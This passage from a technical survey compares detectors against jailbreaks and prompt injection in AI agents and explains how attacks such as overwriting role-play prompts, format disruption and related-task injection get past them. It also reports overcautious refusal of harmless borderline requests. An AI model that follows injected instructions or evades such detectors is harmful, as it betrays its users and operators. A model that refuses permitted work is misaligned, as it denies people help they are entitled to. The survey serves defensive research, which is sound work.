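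| | Intent-FT | 6% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 86% | 98% | 63% |
| | Intention Analysis | 0% | 60% | 48% |
| | Intent-FT | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Intention Analysis blocked every attack that used the fixed template on all three models, but on Qwen it did almost nothing against prompts that changed. The GPT-4.1-mini results somewhat understate its effectiveness because Yeo and colleagues used a cheaper one-call version there. Zhang and colleagues had found that version weaker, especially on one small model, where it let through 39.0% of one set of attacks, compared with 6.12% for the two-call version.

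Intent-FT did better against both revising attacks on every model, though the comparison on Adaptive Attack isn't quite like for like. That attack normally steers its search by how likely the model is to begin with a compliant phrase. An Intent-FT model always begins with an intention, so Yeo and colleagues had the search check for refusal phrases instead, a cruder signal that may have weakened the attack. Intent-FT had little effect on ordinary ability, with scores on three reasoning benchmarks changing by between −4.8 and +1.9 points.

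The intentions also helped models that had not written them. Yeo and colleagues added intentions written by Intent-FT models to PAIR prompts that had already jailbroken the untrained models. GPT-4.1-mini then resisted almost all of the prompts, while Qwen improved much less. This is encouraging for a staged detector, because one component could recover the request and pass it to another.

### A separate analyzer for whole conversations

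An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a User Intent Analyzer that uses the full conversation history. The analyzer is a judge, meaning a general-purpose language model given its question in words, and runs before the target model. It explains its reasoning, labels the request malicious or benign, and names the topic in a few words. To make the verdict more reliable, the system collects several votes. If neither label leads by at least two votes, the system sends the request back to the judge with the competing explanations.

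Zhao and colleagues tested the analyzer on GPT-4.1-mini with two strong attack programs and four collections of harmful requests. On average across the collections, it cut the success rate of DAGR, which attacks in a single message, from 87% to 55%, and that of X-Teaming, which attacks through a conversation, from 91% to 66%. In a larger test with 3,817 requests to the open-weight model GPT-OSS, X-Teaming's success rate barely fell, from 88.7% to 86.6%, even though conversation history was supposed to help with this kind of attack. The tests used history and voting together, so they can't show whether either one contributes.

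Disguised requests are hard to stop partly because attackers learn from each refusal that they need to try something else. Zhao and colleagues found that, among PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, only 12% had done so on the first attempt, but 80% had by the fourth. Their main proposal, ProAct, therefore answers a detected attack with text that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, so that the attacking program stops. Adding it to the intent analyzer lowered average attack success on GPT-4.1-mini from 61% to 25%. However, it also makes false alarms more harmful, because a harmless user would receive convincing nonsense instead of a refusal that they could recognize and dispute.

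### Taking long and encoded inputs apart

A model may overlook a request in the middle of a long document, and an encoded request may not look like a request at all. In February 2026, Shavit (2026), in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, proposed dividing the input before judging it. The detector is "recursive" in that one model writes code that calls a second model, the worker, on each part of the input. It works as follows:

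1. Code tidies the spacing. If the text looks like Base64, a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, the code decodes it.
2. Code splits the text at paragraph breaks or, failing that, every 1,200 characters. Texts under 200 characters stay whole.
3. The worker model judges each segment separately and returns a verdict, a confidence score and any signs of attack.
4. Code combines the verdicts and applies some fixed rules. One rule flags decoded text that is still unreadable.

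Let $y_i$ be the verdict on segment $i$ out of $k$. Before the fixed rules apply, the detector flags the whole input if

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = \text{malicious}] > 0,$$

that is, if the worker flags even one segment. The paper's main text also describes linking clues from different segments to reconstruct a divided request, but this formula, from the appendix, doesn't do that. If every segment looks harmless alone, $m$ is zero and the input passes unless a fixed rule catches it.

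The formula also makes false alarms more likely in long texts. Suppose the worker wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent. A harmless document of 20 segments would then have an 18% chance ($1 - 0.99^{20}$) of raising an alarm. That would be a serious problem for an agent that reads reports or long email threads.

Shavit tested the detector on 400 attacks in the style of AutoDAN, a program that evolves long, readable jailbreak prompts, and on 200 harmless prompts written by a language model. With GPT-5.2, it caught 98.0% of attacks and flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it caught 92.5% and flagged none. GPT-5.2 without the procedure caught only 59.57%, which suggests that dividing the text helps greatly. The exact gain is uncertain because the figures for GPT-5.2 alone are inconsistent: the reported precision of 100% would mean no false alarms,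 but the reported false-positive rate is 1.67%. The procedure took up to three times as long. There are no separate results for encoded prompts, so the value of the decoding step is unknown.

### The analyzing model reads the attack too

All these methods share a weakness because they rely on a language model to read and analyze the hostile text. An attack that can make an agent ignore its rules may therefore also make the analyzer ignore its instructions. The analyzer might then label a harmful request harmless, or carry it out.

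*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Intention Analysis with its own alternative, SENTINEL. The table shows attack success rates for SENTINEL and the two-call version of Intention Analysis. The GCG attack adds a short, mostly meaningless string to a request. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz surround the request with long role-playing instructions, and RADICAL mixes it with harmless requests.

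| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, Intention Analysis | Llama-3.1-8B, SENTINEL | Qwen-2.5-14B, Intention Analysis | Qwen-2.5-14B, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1.00% | 2.33% | 2.67% | 3.00% |
| PAIR | 5.00% | 3.67% | 9.67% | 5.00% |
| AutoDAN | 9.33% | 0.33% | 12.00% | 0.33% |
| GPTFuzz | 8.67% | 0.67% | 13.00% | 0.67% |
| RADICAL | 10.33% | 6.33% | 13.33% | 8.67% |

Intention Analysis was slightly better against the short strings and clearly worse against the long role-playing prompts. Chen and colleagues explain that these prompts overwrite the analysis instruction. In one of their examples, the single-call version skips the analysis and complies. In another, the two-call version correctly identifies a request for a post against masks and vaccines, then writes the post during the analysis call. The answering call refuses, but the harmful text has already been written. An operator can limit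 this kind of damage by hiding the analysis from the user and giving the analyzing model no tools, but the prompt could still corrupt the verdict.

The PAIR figure of 5.00% for Llama-3.1-8B is far below the 32% that Yeo and colleagues found for the same model and defense. They allowed up to 45 attempts per request, and differences in the attacker's budget probably explain much of the gap. Both figures depend on how hard the attacker tried to break the defense.

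The software around the analyzer can create vulnerabilities too. In Shavit's detector, a segment counts as safe if the code can't interpret the worker's response. An attack could therefore get its segment through just by disrupting the response format. Treating unreadable responses as suspicious would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

SENTINEL infers the real request from the model's output instead of asking the model what the prompt means. Chen and colleagues observed that when a jailbreak works, the output matches the real request more closely than the disguise. If the model begins writing a bank notice, the parts of the prompt about a bank notice are probably the request. The software compares the output with the prompt after every ten tokens, up to ten times.

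At each check, it cuts the prompt and the output so far into short overlapping windows. It represents each window by a vector taken from the model's internal state, so that windows with similar meanings have nearby vectors. It then chooses weights $\mathbf{p}$ for the prompt windows and $\mathbf{q}$ for the output windows, each set adding up to one, by solving

$$\min_{\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q}}\; d(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q}) \;-\; \alpha\,\bigl[\,d(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{p}) + d(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{q})\,\bigr].$$

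Here $d(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})$ is the average squared distance between a prompt window and an output window, each picked at random according to its weight, so making it small puts weight on passages that match. Likewise, $d(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{p})$ and $d(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{q})$ measure the spread within the prompt and within the output. Subtracting them rewards variety and keeps all the weight from landing on a single pair of windows. The constant $\alpha$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.25, balances matching against variety.

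The software then deletes low-weight words, which should remove most of the disguise, and feeds the rest back into the model. Without waiting for a written answer, it measures how far the model's internal state moves along a "refusal direction", the average difference between its states for harmful and harmless requests. If this measurement exceeds a threshold based on harmless prompts, the software stops the output and refuses the request.

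Correct extraction seems to matter more here than in Intention Analysis. When Chen and colleagues gave words random weights, the scoring step rated many jailbreaks as harmless. They also used full access to a Vicuna model to optimize attacks against the matching step, and at most 6.67% succeeded. Hiding the request from that step tended to push the output off topic, so the attacker no longer got what they wanted.

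SENTINEL needs access to the model's internal state, which an operator renting a closed model usually doesn't have. It also works only after the model has started to comply. That is tolerable when the output is text that the software can withhold, but an agent's first output may be a command to delete a mailbox, and the check would have to finish before the command ran. Chen and colleagues tested only text responses.

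### When the plain request is still ambiguous

Recovering the real request doesn't always settle whether to help with it. A security researcher and a criminal could both ask, in the same words, how a particular phishing email gets past spam filters, and either could claim to be a researcher. The request may have no disguise to remove, and ignoring the claim to be a researcher could mean discarding a true explanation of why the person is asking.

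In an example from Yeo and colleagues, a user asks for the steps to break into a company's network, supposedly for a gravely ill author's novel. Under Intention Analysis, Qwen accepted storytelling as the purpose and supplied the steps. The Intent-FT version treated the novel as a disguise and refused to give technical details, but offered to help portray computer security realistically in the book. This was the right response to an attack, and it would still have given a real novelist some useful help.

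Someone with a real need for the technical details would be worse off. In Intent-FT's training data, every disguised harmful prompt is an attack, and the harmless prompts come from a collection of reasoning problems. The training data probably contains few honest requests that mention fiction or research, so the model may learn to treat such explanations as signs of deception. Zhao and colleagues' detector and Shavit's both label requests as either malicious or harmless, with no label for unclear ones. Shavit's has a rule that clears flagged text if it looks like reporting, unless it also shows signs of weapon instructions. That rule could spare a journalist or researcher, but an attacker can make a request look like a report.

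Knowing the agent's permitted task resolves some of these cases, as it did when the analyst pasted an attack email into two different agents.

False alarms are much more common on harmless requests that look dangerous. Chen and colleagues measured refusals on 2,000 ordinary requests and on 2,000 harmless questions from OR-Bench, which collects requests close to the boundary of what models refuse. On Llama3-8B, SENTINEL raised refusals from 0.77% to 3.09% for ordinary requests and from 7.44% to 29.70% for borderline ones. On Mistral-7B, borderline refusals rose from 1.73% to 24.66%. SENTINEL did better than a competing defense that alters the model's internal states, which refused 49.04% of borderline requests on Llama3-8B and 67.88% on Mistral-7B. But an agent that refuses roughly a quarter or more of harmless borderline requests would still frustrate people who work in security.

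Intent-FT looks better on this count. Yeo and colleagues tested 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to "smash" an exam. Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer of these questions with Intent-FT than with no defense, while Intention Analysis led to more refusals, apparently because it repeats its safety reminders. This result is weak evidence about how Intent-FT would treat a researcher who asks the phishing question, because that question stays ambiguous even after the kind of careful reading that shows the exam question is harmless. An operator whose users include security staff would do better to test a detector on real requests from those staff.

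## Comparing the requested tasks with the permitted task

After a detector identifies the task requested in an input, it has to determine whether the agent should perform it. A simple test is whether the requested task is related to the permitted one. For example, an email agent has no reason to hand out passwords, however someone phrases the request. PromptSleuth, the August 2025 system by Wang and colleagues, relies on this test. The test works well when attackers request tasks unrelated to the agent's job, but much less well when the tasks are related.

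### How PromptSleuth compares tasks

PromptSleuth takes two texts: the system prompt, which counts as trusted, and the user's message, which doesn't. A judge then works through three steps:

1. **Summarize.** The judge lists the tasks in each text and names each one in two to five words. Tasks from the system prompt are the permitted tasks, and tasks from the user's message are the requested ones.
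2. **Compare.** The judge labels each pair of tasks as related or unrelated. Related tasks must be the same or similar, and the opposite of a permitted task counts as unrelated.
3. **Group.** Related tasks form a cluster around the permitted task. If a requested task stays outside the cluster, PromptSleuth flags the whole input.

Suppose a system prompt gives an agent the job of managing a company's email. A user sends a message requesting a summary of the unread mail and a reply to a supplier. The message also contains an instruction, disguised as a maintenance notice, to send out the company's API token, a string that programs use like a password.

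| Part of the message | Task name | Relation to "manage email" |
|---|---|---|
| Request about the unread mail | Summarize email | Related |
| Request about the supplier | Reply to email | Related |
| Maintenance notice | Send API token | Unrelated |

The token task stays outside the cluster, so PromptSleuth flags the message. An operator who blocks flagged messages would also block the two legitimate requests.

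The short names make the method resistant to rewording. An attacker could misspell the request, bury it in a page of flattery or call the token an "access credential", and the summary should still describe something unrelated to managing email. Trained classifiers often lack this resistance. Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Prompt Guard 2 further until it made no mistakes on a set of known attacks. They then changed what the attacks said while keeping their structure, and the classifier missed 85% of the changed attacks.

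A single prompt covers all three steps. It instructs the judge to treat both texts as data, not commands, but the judge still has to read the attack, which carries the risks described in the previous section.

### Which tasks to compare

The published prompt and the paper's pseudocode use different rules for the final decision. Let $P$ be the set of permitted tasks and $U$ the set of tasks in the user's message. Let $r(a,b)$ equal 1 if the judge labels tasks $a$ and $b$ as related, and 0 if not. The published prompt tells the judge to flag the input if

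$$r(u,p) = 0 \quad \text{for at least one pair } u \in U,\; p \in P.$$

The pseudocode instead puts all the tasks into one pool, $T = P \cup U$, and flags the input if some task $t$ in the pool has no relatives at all:

$$r(t,t') = 0 \quad \text{for every other } t' \in T.$$

The difference matters when an agent has two jobs. Suppose an agent is allowed to manage both email and a calendar, and the judge considers these tasks unrelated. The last column of the table shows a corrected rule, explained below.

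| Tasks in the user's message | Published prompt | Pseudocode | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to email; add calendar event | Flagged | Accepted | Accepted |
| Reply to email | Flagged | Flagged | Accepted |
| Reply to email; add calendar event; look up API token; send API token | Flagged | Accepted | Flagged |

The published prompt flags both harmless messages because replying to an email has nothing to do with managing a calendar. Taken literally, the prompt would flag almost everything this agent's users ask for. The pseudocode accepts the message that uses both permitted tasks, but flags the plain email reply because the calendar task then has no related task in the pool. More seriously, it accepts the theft of the token, because looking up a token and sending it are related. An attacker can get past the rule just by asking for two related things.

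Both problems go away if a requested task needs at least one relative among the permitted tasks, and nothing in the untrusted text can serve as that relative. The detector then flags the input if some $u \in U$ has

$$r(u,p) = 0 \quad \text{for every } p \in P.$$

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues more generally for comparing against trusted tasks only. If a decision depends on features of attacker-controlled text, the attacker can change those features while keeping the injected task. For indirect injection, the trusted task would be the user's request, and the tasks to check against it would come from the tool output.

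Wang and colleagues don't say which rule produced their results. It may not matter much for their simpler tests, in which the system prompt permits only one task, such as translating a text, because the published prompt and the corrected rule then always agree. A capable judge might also ignore the literal wording and apply the corrected rule, but an operator can't count on that.

### Results

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, PromptSleuth-Bench, by extending AgentDojo and the test set of an earlier detector, DataSentinel. The easy level uses known attack techniques against an agent with one task. The medium level adds techniques that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as emotional appeals, threats and promises of reward. The hard level mixes injected tasks with several legitimate ones.

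The table compares PromptSleuth with two other detectors. DataSentinel is a model trained to repeat a secret key, so an output without the key suggests that an injected instruction interfered. PromptArmor prompts a language model to find and remove injected instructions. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate.

| Benchmark | DataSentinel | PromptArmor | PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini |
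|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel's test set | 0% / 0% | 0.7% / 3.7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PromptSleuth-Bench | 5.0% / 66.7% | 9.3% / 8.3% | 14.5% / 0.09% | 0.08% / 0.07% |
| AgentDojo | 0.01% / 48.8% | 3.6% / 11.7% | 2.9% / 5.3% | 2.4% / 3.4% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, PromptSleuth missed almost no attacks on its own benchmark but flagged about one harmless input in seven. Most of these false alarms came from inputs with several tasks, where the judge treated task-like passages in the data as requests. They nearly disappeared with GPT-5-mini, which summarizes more reliably, so the weak step was the summary rather than the comparison.

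False-positive rates this high are not unusual for detectors that prompt a model. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), even the highest-scoring prompted detector flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless web pages.

When attacks are rare, PromptSleuth's low false-negative rate doesn't mean that a flagged input is almost always an attack, though Wang and colleagues argue that it does. With ten attacks in 1,000 messages, a false-positive rate of 14.5% would produce about 143 false alarms.

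The near-perfect score on PromptSleuth-Bench may also overstate how well the method works, because the benchmark suits it. In the benchmark's sample prompts, the agent's job is to translate a text and the injection tells it to print a fixed word, so the two tasks are easy to tell apart. AgentDojo is a harder test because many of its attacker goals use the same application as the user's task. GPT-5-mini missed nearly 50 times as large a share of attacks on AgentDojo as on PromptSleuth-Bench.

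The figures for the competing detectors are somewhat doubtful too. DataSentinel missed 66.7% of attacks on PromptSleuth-Bench overall, but no more than 55% at any of the three levels when each was tested separately. These results can't all come from the same data and settings.

### Model size, prompt length and reasoning

PromptSleuth took an average of 1.8 seconds per input with GPT-4.1-mini and 13.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini. The same models took 1.5 and 5.6 seconds to answer a trivial question. Wang and colleagues recommend GPT-4.1-mini as the best balance of speed, accuracy and cost, but with that model PromptSleuth flagged one harmless input in seven. Newer models have probably improved the trade-off.

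To see which design choices mattered, Wang and colleagues ran smaller tests on 100 inputs, 57 harmless and 43 malicious. Both "mini" models classified every input correctly. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano missed 19 of the 43 attacks. It often summarized the data instead of the instructions, and it linked unrelated tasks, such as summarizing a text and judging its sentiment. GPT-5-nano missed one attack and raised four false alarms. The researchers left out locally run open-source models because they did badly in early trials.

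A medium-length prompt with instructions for each step did best. It took 1.35 seconds, while a long version with background and a detailed method took 5.23 seconds and was not consistently more accurate. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-nano's false-negative rate fell from 14.9% to 9.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 0% to 14.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge already reasons by following the three steps, and that writing an explanation interferes.

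These tests are too small to support firm conclusions. At its false-positive rate on the full benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini would have raised about eight false alarms on the 57 harmless inputs. It raised none, so the sample was probably easier than the benchmark. The reasoning results don't fit the sample either. No whole number of attacks out of 43 gives 14.9%, and the same GPT-4.1-nano had missed 44.2% in the comparison of models.

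### When the injected task resembles the permitted one

PromptSleuth assumes that an injected task is unrelated to the permitted one. Wang and colleagues themselves give a counterexample from AgentDojo, in which a user asks for the cheapest hotel and the injected instruction is to book the most expensive one. A summary of a few words may well reduce both requests to "book hotel". PromptSleuth's prompt counts opposite tasks as unrelated, but that rule doesn't help if the summary has already removed the words that made them opposite. PromptSleuth missed some attacks because the judge similarly treated "write an email" and "send an email" as one task.

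The email agent from the start of this report has the same problem. PromptSleuth would summarize the planted order to forward invoices to an outside address as something like "forward email", and the order to empty a shared mailbox as "delete email". Both sound like managing email. Short summaries protect PromptSleuth from rewording, but they would probably omit the details that make these orders attacks: the outside address in the first and the operator's ban on deleting in the second.

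*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) classifies attacks partly by how they relate to the user's task. An off-topic injection in an invoice might be a request for an advertisement, while an on-topic one might be an instruction to report the total as $50 instead of $500. The on-topic attack changes only the content of the agent's answer, not what the agent does. Of six publicly documented attacks on real products, the paper classes two as on-topic. In one, a user asks a coding agent to deal with a problem report in a public GitHub project, and text in the report makes the agent publish information from the user's private projects.

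Whether two tasks are related also depends on how broadly they are described. Chang and colleagues count booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, though both involve travel. An injected flight booking is related to the permitted task if PromptSleuth's judge summarizes that task as "plan travel", but unrelated if the summary is "book hotel". The verdict can therefore depend on the wording of a summary that neither the operator nor the user sees.

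Agents may also be more likely to obey injections that resemble their task. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), agents attempted the injected task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked them to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an injected order to send something resembles the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern. When an agent is summarizing a financial report, a fake compliance notice can present forwarding the report to a regulator as part of the job. A secret extra recipient on a thank-you email is much harder to pass off that way. If this pattern holds generally, a relatedness test is weakest against the attacks most likely to succeed.

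Chang and colleagues found similar evidence in a small experiment. They took 40 AgentDojo attacks that had all failed against an undefended agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna. They then had a model rewrite each attack to stay on topic, change only the content of the agent's actions or answers, and apply only under a stated condition. Seven of the 40 new versions (17.5%) succeeded with no defense, and three (7.5%) succeeded with PromptArmor. The rewrites changed all three properties at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from staying on topic. They did not test PromptSleuth.

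The comparison is even harder when the user delegates part of the task to a document. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to download a dataset and said the necessary information was in a document, which also contained a planted order to open ten terminal windows. A language-model checker approved opening the windows because the user had pointed the agent to the document, which made the order look like part of the task.

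The assumption can also cause false positives, since many unrelated requests are harmless. If a user asked the email agent for the capital of France, PromptSleuth would report an injection, because it lacks the separate class for out-of-scope requests that is used with the Intent Profile.

### What a more precise system prompt would cost

Responding to the hotel example, Wang and colleagues say operators can write system prompts that state exactly what the model may and may not do. They also suggest combining PromptSleuth with detectors that look at wording. Precise limits would help with the email agent. If the system prompt lists "delete email" as a forbidden task, the judge can compare the request with that instead of with "manage email".

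But someone has to write those limits and keep them current, and each one can block a legitimate request that nobody anticipated. More importantly, the limit that matters in the hotel case appears only in the current user's request, so no operator can write it in advance. The detector would have to extract the limit from that request, and the summary would have to preserve it.

One way to do this is to store the details separately from the task name. The user's request would become "book hotel" with the condition "lowest price", and the injected one would become "book hotel" with the conflicting condition "highest price". The same approach could record recipients, amounts and account numbers. It would make PromptSleuth more complex, and the judge would need to decide which details matter. It also can't help when the user never stated the detail, as with the unnamed account in AgentDojo's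 bill-payment task.

### AlignSentinel: reading the model's attention

A detector can avoid the summary altogether by measuring how the agent's own model processes the two texts. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, do this with attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens while processing each new one. They sort inputs into three classes:

- A misaligned input contains an instruction that tries to override the trusted one.
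- An aligned input contains an instruction that is consistent with the trusted one.
- A non-instruction input neither reinforces nor contradicts the trusted instruction.

When a detector checks a user's message, the trusted instruction is the system prompt, and when it checks tool output, the trusted instruction is the user's request. Many older detectors in effect merge the first two classes, so they raise an alarm when a grammar tool returns an instruction to use the active voice to a writing assistant.

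In an example from Jia and colleagues, the system prompt tells a coding agent to avoid infinite loops. Three versions of the user's message ask for the same function, but one adds that infinite loops are allowed, another repeats that the code must not contain them, and the third adds nothing. A short summary would probably reduce all three to "generate code" and miss the difference. The difference does appear in the model's attention, because tokens in a misaligned input tend to attend less to the trusted instruction.

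A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute separate weights. For token $i$ of the input and token $j$ of the trusted instruction, AlignSentinel collects the weights from every head in every layer into a vector $\mathbf{z}_{i,j}$. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this vector has 1,024 numbers. The better of the two versions passes each vector through a small neural network, $f_{\text{enc}}$, and then averages the results over all pairs of tokens:

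$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{z}_{i,j}),$$

where $|x|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the input and the trusted instruction in tokens. A final layer turns $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ into a probability for each class. The other version averages the raw vectors first, which is cheaper but loses detail about individual tokens.

### PVDetector: measuring a sense of violation

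*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026), by a different team from PromptSleuth's, starts from a case in which an attack got a recipe agent to answer a question about recycling. The agent still remarked that the subject was outside its role, which suggested that the model had detected the violation even while committing it.

To measure this, they write about 30 pairs of questions for an agent. One question in each pair breaks the agent's policy ($x_i^+$) and the other complies ($x_i^-$). They run the model on each question and record its internal state, or hidden state, at the last token. As with SENTINEL's refusal direction, the average difference between the $N$ pairs at layer $l$ gives a direction:

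$$\mathbf{v}^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{h}^l(x_i^+) - \mathbf{h}^l(x_i^-)\right].$$

A new input $x$ gets a score for how far its hidden state lies along this direction:

$$s^l(x) = \frac{\mathbf{h}^l(x) \cdot \mathbf{v}^l}{\lVert \mathbf{v}^l \rVert}.$$

PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two kinds of question. It flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold set using 100 harmless questions. Attacks lowered the scores of forbidden requests, but in the later layers those scores usually stayed well above the scores of harmless requests.

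### Access and results

The table shows what each method needs and how it performed in its own paper's main tests. The AlignSentinel figures are for its better version on the model Qwen3-8B.

| | AlignSentinel | PVDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attention weights of the agent's model | Hidden states of the agent's model |
| Preparation | 1,600 to 3,200 labeled examples per subject area, to train a classifier | About 30 pairs of questions per agent, no training |
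| Tested on | User messages and tool outputs | User messages, some with images |
| False-positive rate | 0–1% | 0.3–3.7% |
| False-negative rate | 0–1% | 0–2.5% |

Like SENTINEL, both methods need a model whose internal signals the operator can read. PVDetector is fast, taking about 0.11 seconds per input. PromptSleuth needs only ordinary access to a language model, which can be different from the one that runs the agent.

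AlignSentinel performed fairly well outside its own data. On IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, its better version made almost no mistakes on tool outputs. On user messages, it missed 4% to about 10% of conflicts, depending on the model. IHEval's system prompts often contain just one rule, such as a ban on commas, and no description of the agent's job.

PVDetector's results are harder to interpret because Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested it only on harmless questions that the agent had accepted and forbidden questions that it had refused when asked plainly. With Qwen2.5-7B, the recipe agent had accepted 79% of the harmless questions and the travel agent 75%. The discarded harmless questions are probably the ones most likely to cause false alarms, so the real false-positive rate could be considerably higher. When the researchers translated the direction $\mathbf{v}^l$ into words,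 the list included "sorry", "unable" and "cannot" as well as "outside" and "irrelevant", so PVDetector may partly be measuring whether the model is inclined to refuse.

Most of the forbidden questions in the main tests were also far off topic, such as general-knowledge questions for the recipe agent. A harder test used a factory agent that may read production data but not change anything, and its harmless and forbidden requests were about the same machines. PVDetector caught all the attacks and raised false alarms on 3.67% of harmless requests. This is the best evidence that it can separate similar tasks, although the test had only 100 forbidden requests.

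A direction learned for one agent doesn't always work for another. With Llama-3.1-8B, using the travel agent's direction for the recipe agent let through 26.67% of one type of attack. An operator would need to write new pairs for each agent, but writing 30 pairs is not much work.

Both papers test an attacker who optimizes the input to evade the detector. AlignSentinel's false-negative rate rose from 0% to between 5% and 8%, while PVDetector's stayed at 0%. In both, the attacks optimized to evade detection were also less effective at controlling the model. Each paper tested only one optimization method, so the evidence is limited.

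### What else could the internal signals be tracking?

A detector trained on a model's internal signals may learn something other than the conflict between two tasks. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested simple classifiers on an agent's hidden states as it worked through AgentDojo. The classifiers had looked nearly perfect in the usual evaluation, but a baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts did almost as well.

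Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. The standard classifiers flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data cut these false alarms to 17% and 11% in applications the classifiers had seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the retrained classifiers caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text.

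They did not test AlignSentinel or PVDetector, but both could have related weaknesses. In PVDetector's main tests, a language model wrote the harmless questions while the forbidden ones came from public datasets, so the direction could partly reflect a difference in style. The factory test avoids this because the same model wrote both kinds. AlignSentinel's user messages are fairly well matched, since an aligned and a misaligned message can differ only in whether the added sentence supports or contradicts the system prompt. Its tool outputs are less well matched because GPT-4o produced the malicious ones in a separate step. An operator can check for such shortcuts by replacing an injected instruction in real tool outputs with a harmless one of the same length and format, and seeing whether the detector still raises an alarm.

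## Tracing which instructions the agent is about to follow

An indirect injection fails if the agent ignores it, so a detector can check whether the agent is about to follow an instruction from untrusted content. Kang and colleagues have the model list the instructions it intends to follow. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) checks a tool call after the agent proposes it. Both methods work before the call runs, whereas the monitor based on an Intent Profile evaluated runs that had already finished.

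### How IntentGuard obtains the list

Kang and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA and two American universities, released their system, IntentGuard, in late 2025. It labels each part of the model's input as trusted or untrusted. In the simplest setup, the system prompt and the user's message are trusted, and everything that tools return is untrusted. IntentGuard then takes three steps:

1. The model lists the instructions in its input that it intends to follow.
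2. Software traces each listed instruction to the passage it came from.
3. If that passage is untrusted, IntentGuard either alerts the user and waits for confirmation, or masks the passage and runs the model again.

The list comes from a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Such a model often mentions the instructions it is following, but in no fixed format, even when the system prompt asks for one. IntentGuard therefore writes parts of the reasoning itself. It starts the reasoning with a sentence that introduces a list of instructions, and the model continues from there. When the model ends its reasoning, IntentGuard removes the end marker and inserts a request to revise the list. The revision can catch an instruction that the model adopted partway through. Removing the end marker also prevents an attacker from ending the reasoning before the model has listed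 anything.

IntentGuard also gives the model a worked example in which a planted instruction is missing from the first list but appears in the revised one. By default, the software traces every instruction in either list.

IntentGuard needs the model to list any planted instruction it plans to follow, but doesn't try to make the model ignore such instructions. The model produces the list and the answer in a single run, so IntentGuard adds little text and doesn't need a separate judge. However, the operator has to be able to write into the model's reasoning, which is usually impossible with a rented closed model.

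### A calendar example

This example adapts and shortens one of Kang and colleagues' prompts. A user asks the model to check whether they are free for lunch at noon and, if so, to create an event with Sarah. The calendar tool returns two meetings, both over by 11:30, and a planted line about emailing Mark Black. The model's revised list contains the lunch request and a second entry, "Send Mark Black an email with subject Urgency".

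To trace the second entry, IntentGuard moves a window along the input. The window is half as long as the listed instruction and advances by an eighth of the instruction's length. This instruction has eight words, so the window covers four words and moves one word at a time. At each position, the software compares the words in the window with the words in the instruction, ignoring order and repetition. If $W$ is the set of words in the window and $L$ the set in the listed instruction, a simplified version of the score is

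$$\text{score} = \frac{|W \cap L|}{|W|}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold for a match is 0.7.

| Part of the input | Window | Shared words | Score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | create an event with | an, with | 0.50 | No |
| Calendar output | meeting ends at 11:30 | none | 0.00 | No |
| Calendar output | 11:30 First send an | send, an | 0.50 | No |
| Calendar output | First send an email | send, an, email | 0.75 | Yes |
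| Calendar output | an email to Mark | an, email, Mark | 0.75 | Yes |
| Calendar output | Mark Black with subject | all four | 1.00 | Yes |

The software joins the matching windows, which together cover the planted line. Since the calendar output is untrusted, IntentGuard intervenes. In alert mode, it asks the user whether to send the email. In recovery mode, it masks the line and reruns the model. With only the two meetings left in the calendar output, the model creates the lunch event.

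Any overlap with untrusted text triggers an intervention. Taken literally, this rule would also flag the user's own request if an email quoted it.

Simple word matching works well here because the model has to repeat its instructions almost verbatim. With Qwen3-32B, matching by meaning instead left the attack success rate almost unchanged (9.4% versus 9.2%) and took more than three times as long. The traced and true passages overlapped by 97% to 99% across a range of window lengths and thresholds, so IntentGuard will very probably find the source of an instruction if the model lists it.

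### Results on AgentDojo and Mind2Web

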